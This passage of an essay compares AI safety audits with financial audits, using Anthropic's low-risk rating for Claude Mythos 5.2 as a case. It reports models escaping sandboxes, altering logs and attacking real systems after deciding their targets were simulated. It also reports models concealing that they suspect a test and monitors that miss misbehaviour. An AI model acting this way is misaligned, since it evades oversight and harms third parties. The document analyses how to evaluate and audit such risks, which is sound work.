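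An ordinary financial audit also falls short of the highest levels. It gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material error or fraud, and Brundage and colleagues write in their appendix on financial auditing that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. They also describe an "expectations gap", in which the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud. A "level 1" label on a safety report could cause the same misunderstanding. Brundage and colleagues accept that level 1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

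Part of the difficulty at the top two levels comes from AI itself. An accountant mainly worries that managers are lying, but an AI auditor also has to consider that the models may have altered the logs, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Who would audit the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and take away the credentials of bad ones. A government would give final approval to its standards. The body could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. It could start work before better tests of models exist, since much of what it would look for, such as conflicts of interest and missing evidence, doesn't depend on them.

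A body that inspected AI auditors would have few to inspect at first. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised safety evaluators probably have a few hundred full-time staff in total, including 21 to 50 at METR. They propose letting large professional firms hire specialists as subcontractors, training academics, and building an accreditation programme. Product testing grew in a similar way once companies and regulators demanded it.

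Apollo Research's pilot uses six people for four months, or two person-years. If 15 developers each needed four such assessments a year, the work would take 120 person-years annually. The existing field could just about supply that, leaving little time to invent better tests or work for governments. More demand could attract more people, although AI companies compete for them and pay far more.

Audits could also turn into box-ticking, a concern PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly raised about financial auditors. An AI auditor with a checklist could approve a developer that meets every item and is still dangerous. Brundage and colleagues reply that standards should set the goals and let auditors choose their methods and widen their scope when they find something odd. They concede that if auditors have too much freedom, companies will shop for the most agreeable one. That is probably the bigger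 danger in the first few years, since there are hardly any agreed minimum standards yet.

Capture is harder to prevent in such a small field. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, formed a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. SEC rules bar auditors from having such direct business relationships with their clients. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it would find it awkward to report that a product it helps to sell was unsafe.

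Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of conflicts, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the oversight body's board members, and giving many seats to people from outside both industries. They accept that very strict rules could leave almost nobody qualified. Some of the group work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from a law requiring audits.

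Even a strong oversight body can have this problem. Between 2015 and 2017, people who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG helped KPMG partners obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 over that and other misconduct.

Letting companies choose their own auditors may be the easiest part to change. In their appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. They don't choose one, because there is little evidence on how well these work. The best-known test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and others assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central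 fund, and had others recheck a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the payment. Illinois could still copy all of those changes before 2028 by charging each large developer a levy and assigning the auditors itself.

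## Claude Mythos 5.2's low-risk rating: can a safety claim be checked like an account?

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. The rating covers what the model might do on its own, for example while working on Anthropic's code with little supervision. Anthropic separately rates the risk of people using the model to make weapons. Auditors working under the Illinois law will probably meet claims like the low rating, and they would first have to find out what that rating is based on.

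### The argument behind the rating

The full argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, and the November safety report updates it for the new model. It goes roughly like this:

1. The models probably can't do much in secret.
2. The misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. A severe, undiscovered fault that affects everything a model does is very unlikely.
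4. Undiscovered faults that appear only in some situations would do little harm on average.
5. If a model did have such faults, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.
6. Anthropic has thought of the important ways things could go wrong, including somebody deliberately building a fault into a model.

Every step is a judgement, and Anthropic is surer of some than of others. It thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has a fault that affects everything it does. To use invented numbers, if the chance of such a fault is 2% and the safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the risk is 0.8%. If the chance of the fault is 10%, the risk is 4%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the chance of a fault, which nobody can look up.

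Anthropic bases the third step partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the tests in the November safety report. Anthropic watched how the model behaved during training and in a pilot with users, ran an automated audit of its behaviour, examined its internal workings and measured how well it could evade controls.

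In one of those tests, which used a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 broke out in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, already scored 3.3% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The test covers one behavior in one artificial setting, so it supports only a small part of the argument.

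The ratings haven't followed this measurement. In June Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". (The safety report's executive summary first said "low", which Anthropic corrected to match the body.) In August it raised the rating to "low", citing increased uncertainty after models had broken into real systems during tests. It kept "low" for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5, which left its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, therefore started with a lower risk rating than the model that did so in 3.1%. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because what Anthropic learned in between made it less sure of all its models, but nobody could work out the rating from the test results.

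Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is low. He also writes that ratings like this are ultimately "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides how it feels about it. He thinks the decisions are usually good.

### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

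AISI designs some of its tests to look like ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes using models as coding assistants in a mock AI company and checking whether they sabotage safety research. Testers want to infer from good behaviour there that a model would behave well in a real company, but they can only do so if the two settings are alike in whatever affects the model's behaviour. If the model suspects it is being tested, it may be behaving well only because it thinks somebody is checking.

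The 96% needs careful reading, though, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it. A model that also wondered about tests during real work would score just as high. And the number wouldn't matter much if the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test.

Anthropic has measured something closer to this. In its automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for test awareness means the awareness shaped a real choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices,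 so readers can't tell whether to adjust the other results up or down.

What a model writes doesn't reliably show whether it suspects a test. In AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor had identified fewer tests and mentioned them more often. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.3. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones. They also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests those tests already looked artificial to the model. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to get better at hiding what they have noticed.

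Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection, which was normal for its tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI then recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

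They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. I think that is right, and it leaves the evidence lopsided, because a bad test result still counts against a model while a good one counts for less than it used to.

AISI's access depends on the developer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, two months before Mythos 5.2 came out.

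### How an auditor checks a bank balance

Suppose a company's accounts show $40 million in a bank on 31 December. The auditor asks the bank directly how much was in the account that day, and the bank checks its own records and replies to the auditor. If the bank says $4 million, the accounts are wrong. The fraud at Wirecard lasted so long partly because EY failed to do this properly.

An account balance can be checked because the bank keeps its own record for its own purposes. The balance is also a single figure that doesn't change when someone counts it. Nobody keeps a separate record of whether Mythos 5.2 is dangerous. Its transcripts are the closest thing, but Anthropic holds them, and they show only what the model has done so far.

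Companies that know the date of a count can still prepare for it. In 2008 Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet shortly before the end of a quarter and took them back days later, which made it look less indebted than it was. The bank's bankruptcy examiner exposed the practice in 2010, after investors had lost their money. This would be much harder for a company that had to publish its average debt over the quarter. The equivalent for AI models is to monitor their behavior in ordinary use as well as in tests.

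### Accounts contain guesses too

Cash is easy to check, but many of the largest figures in a company's accounts are estimates. When they are published, some of these estimates are about as hard to check as a safety rating.

Under IFRS, a bank that lends €1 billion to small businesses must immediately deduct the losses it expects, before any borrower has missed a payment. If it expects 2% of the loans to default in the next year and to lose half the money on each, it deducts €10 million. If 3% default, it loses €15 million, and the extra €5 million comes out of its profit. American banks do something similar. In the first half of 2020, JPMorgan Chase added more than $15 billion to its reserves because it expected the pandemic to cause a wave of defaults. When the wave didn't come, the bank took $5.2 billion back out in the first quarter of 2021.

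Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets minus its debts. It stays in the buyer's accounts until the buyer admits the business is worth less. Hewlett-Packard bought the software company Autonomy for about $11 billion in 2011 and wrote off $8.8 billion a year later, blaming most of the loss on accounting tricks at Autonomy. Managers use their own forecasts to judge whether goodwill has lost value, and investors have complained to the IASB that companies often recognise these losses too late.

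Some investments, such as a fund's stake in a private company, have no market price. The fund values them with its own model, and when it sells them, it finds out how good the model was.

Auditors can't confirm any of these figures with a third party. They test the company's data and assumptions, or compare its estimate with one of their own. American auditing standards also require them to review the previous year's important estimates for signs of bias. If a bank sets aside too little for bad loans every year, a pattern will show, because thousands of loans fall due.

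There is no set date when a catastrophe rating can be checked against the outcome. Suppose a developer's "low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, and the true chance is 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% if the developer were right and 90% if it were wrong, so ten quiet years would barely help distinguish the two. It would take about 330 quiet years before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1. A catastrophe would correct the estimate sooner, but the rating is supposed to help prevent one. More experience with AI reporting wouldn't change this arithmetic.

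Smaller events can lead a company to correct a rating, as the break-ins led Anthropic to change its rating from "very low" to "low". But a bank that revises its loan losses has to say by how many euros. Readers can't tell from a change of wording whether the estimated risk doubled or rose twentyfold.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a developer tests a model 3,000 times for some dangerous behaviour and never sees it. If the tests are independent and the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians get the same limit with a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean tests.

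A rate of 0.1% sounds small, but people use these models a great deal:

| Clean tests | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But to rule out a failure rate above one in 10 million uses, a developer would need 30 million tests without a failure. Ten thousand wrong answers about recipes would be tolerable, but 10,000 attacks on people's servers would not.

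The limit also depends on the tests being independent. The 3,000 tests could be 30 scenarios that the developer ran 100 times each with small changes. If a model tends to pass or fail a whole scenario, the developer has something closer to 30 tests, and 30 tests without a failure only put the failure rate below about 10%.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that the tests resemble real use, which the test results can't confirm. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the same 3,000 tests, always behaved well when suspicious, and was never suspicious in real use, only the other 120 tests would show how it behaves there. Those 120 tests would put the failure rate below about 2.5%, which allows up to about 250,000 failures in 10 million uses. This is a pessimistic case, since AISI's 96% comes from different tests and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way.

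Financial auditors use the same statistics when they check a sample of invoices. They can draw a random sample from all of last year's invoices because those invoices already exist. METR could do this with the agents' old messages at OpenAI, but nobody can draw a random sample from next year's uses of a model.

### A trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems by testing people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

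Help from the models made no significant difference. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

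This is much better evidence than a model's score on written questions. The internet group provides a baseline by showing what people can do without the model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a few talented participants explain the result. The models were also answering ordinary questions from people at a workbench, so they had fewer signs that they were being tested.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%, it would have needed more than 400 people in each group. The trial also tested novices, whereas developers' higher biological thresholds concern experts and well-funded teams.

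Delay is the bigger difficulty. The results came out about six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models. By November 2026 Anthropic had also released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, all of which it places above its lower biological threshold. A company's annual accounts also arrive late, but the company has usually changed little by then. Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready for each new model, though they couldn't make the cells grow faster.

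The trial also measured how much models help people, which isn't what the Mythos 5.2 rating is about. But testers could use random assignment for misalignment too. They could give a model the same task many times, add strong hints that it is being tested to a randomly chosen half of the runs, remove as many hints as possible from the rest, and compare how often it misbehaves. That would provide the missing estimate of how much test awareness matters, though an imperfect one, because the model might suspect a test in both halves.

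### Auditing the process instead

An auditor arguably doesn't need to confirm that the risk is low. When financial auditors review goodwill, they check that the company followed the rules, used real data and disclosed its main assumptions, but they don't promise that the goodwill is worth what the accounts show. An AI auditor could do the same with the Mythos 5.2 rating by checking that Anthropic tested the version it released, that the 3.1% includes every run, and that nobody changed the test after seeing the results. The auditor should also catch errors like the different ratings in the June safety report.

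METR (2026) also evaluated Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, using what it calls an early version of the model. Its observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model came out, and an auditor would want to know what changed in that time. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, and METR approved the final text.

Incident counts are well suited to auditing, and Anthropic's own count shows why they need it. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude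 to review, and the search found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Auditors find it harder to detect a debt missing from a company's books than to check one that is recorded. They look for missing debts by reviewing payments the company made after the year ended. An AI auditor could similarly look for missing incidents by comparing the developer's incident list with complaints from outsiders and with network records. This would also catch incidents that happen outside the developer's own systems. AISI, not Anthropic, ran the hacking exercise with Mythos 5, so a search of Anthropic's logs might never have found it.

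Counts of misbehavior can also miss cases. UK AISI built a monitor to find models cheating in its tests, improved it several times, and still describes the totals as lower bounds. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. The invalid excuses that Mythos 5 gave would be a particular problem for an auditor who relied on a model's written reasoning.

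A flawless process audit could also leave the public knowing little about how dangerous a model is. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, an auditor can confirm that the developer ran every test and recorded every result correctly, but the results will still be misleading.

The process behind the rating is still worth auditing, because nobody outside the company can reliably check it now and the methods for doing so already exist. Safety auditors could also adopt financial auditors' practice of comparing old estimates with what actually happened. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish a forecast of something that will happen often enough to count, such as how many times per million tasks the model will use a credential nobody gave it. Three months later, an auditor would compare the forecast with the logs. A developer whose forecasts were always too low would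 build up a record of bias, like a bank that keeps underestimating its loan losses, and readers could trust its other ratings less.
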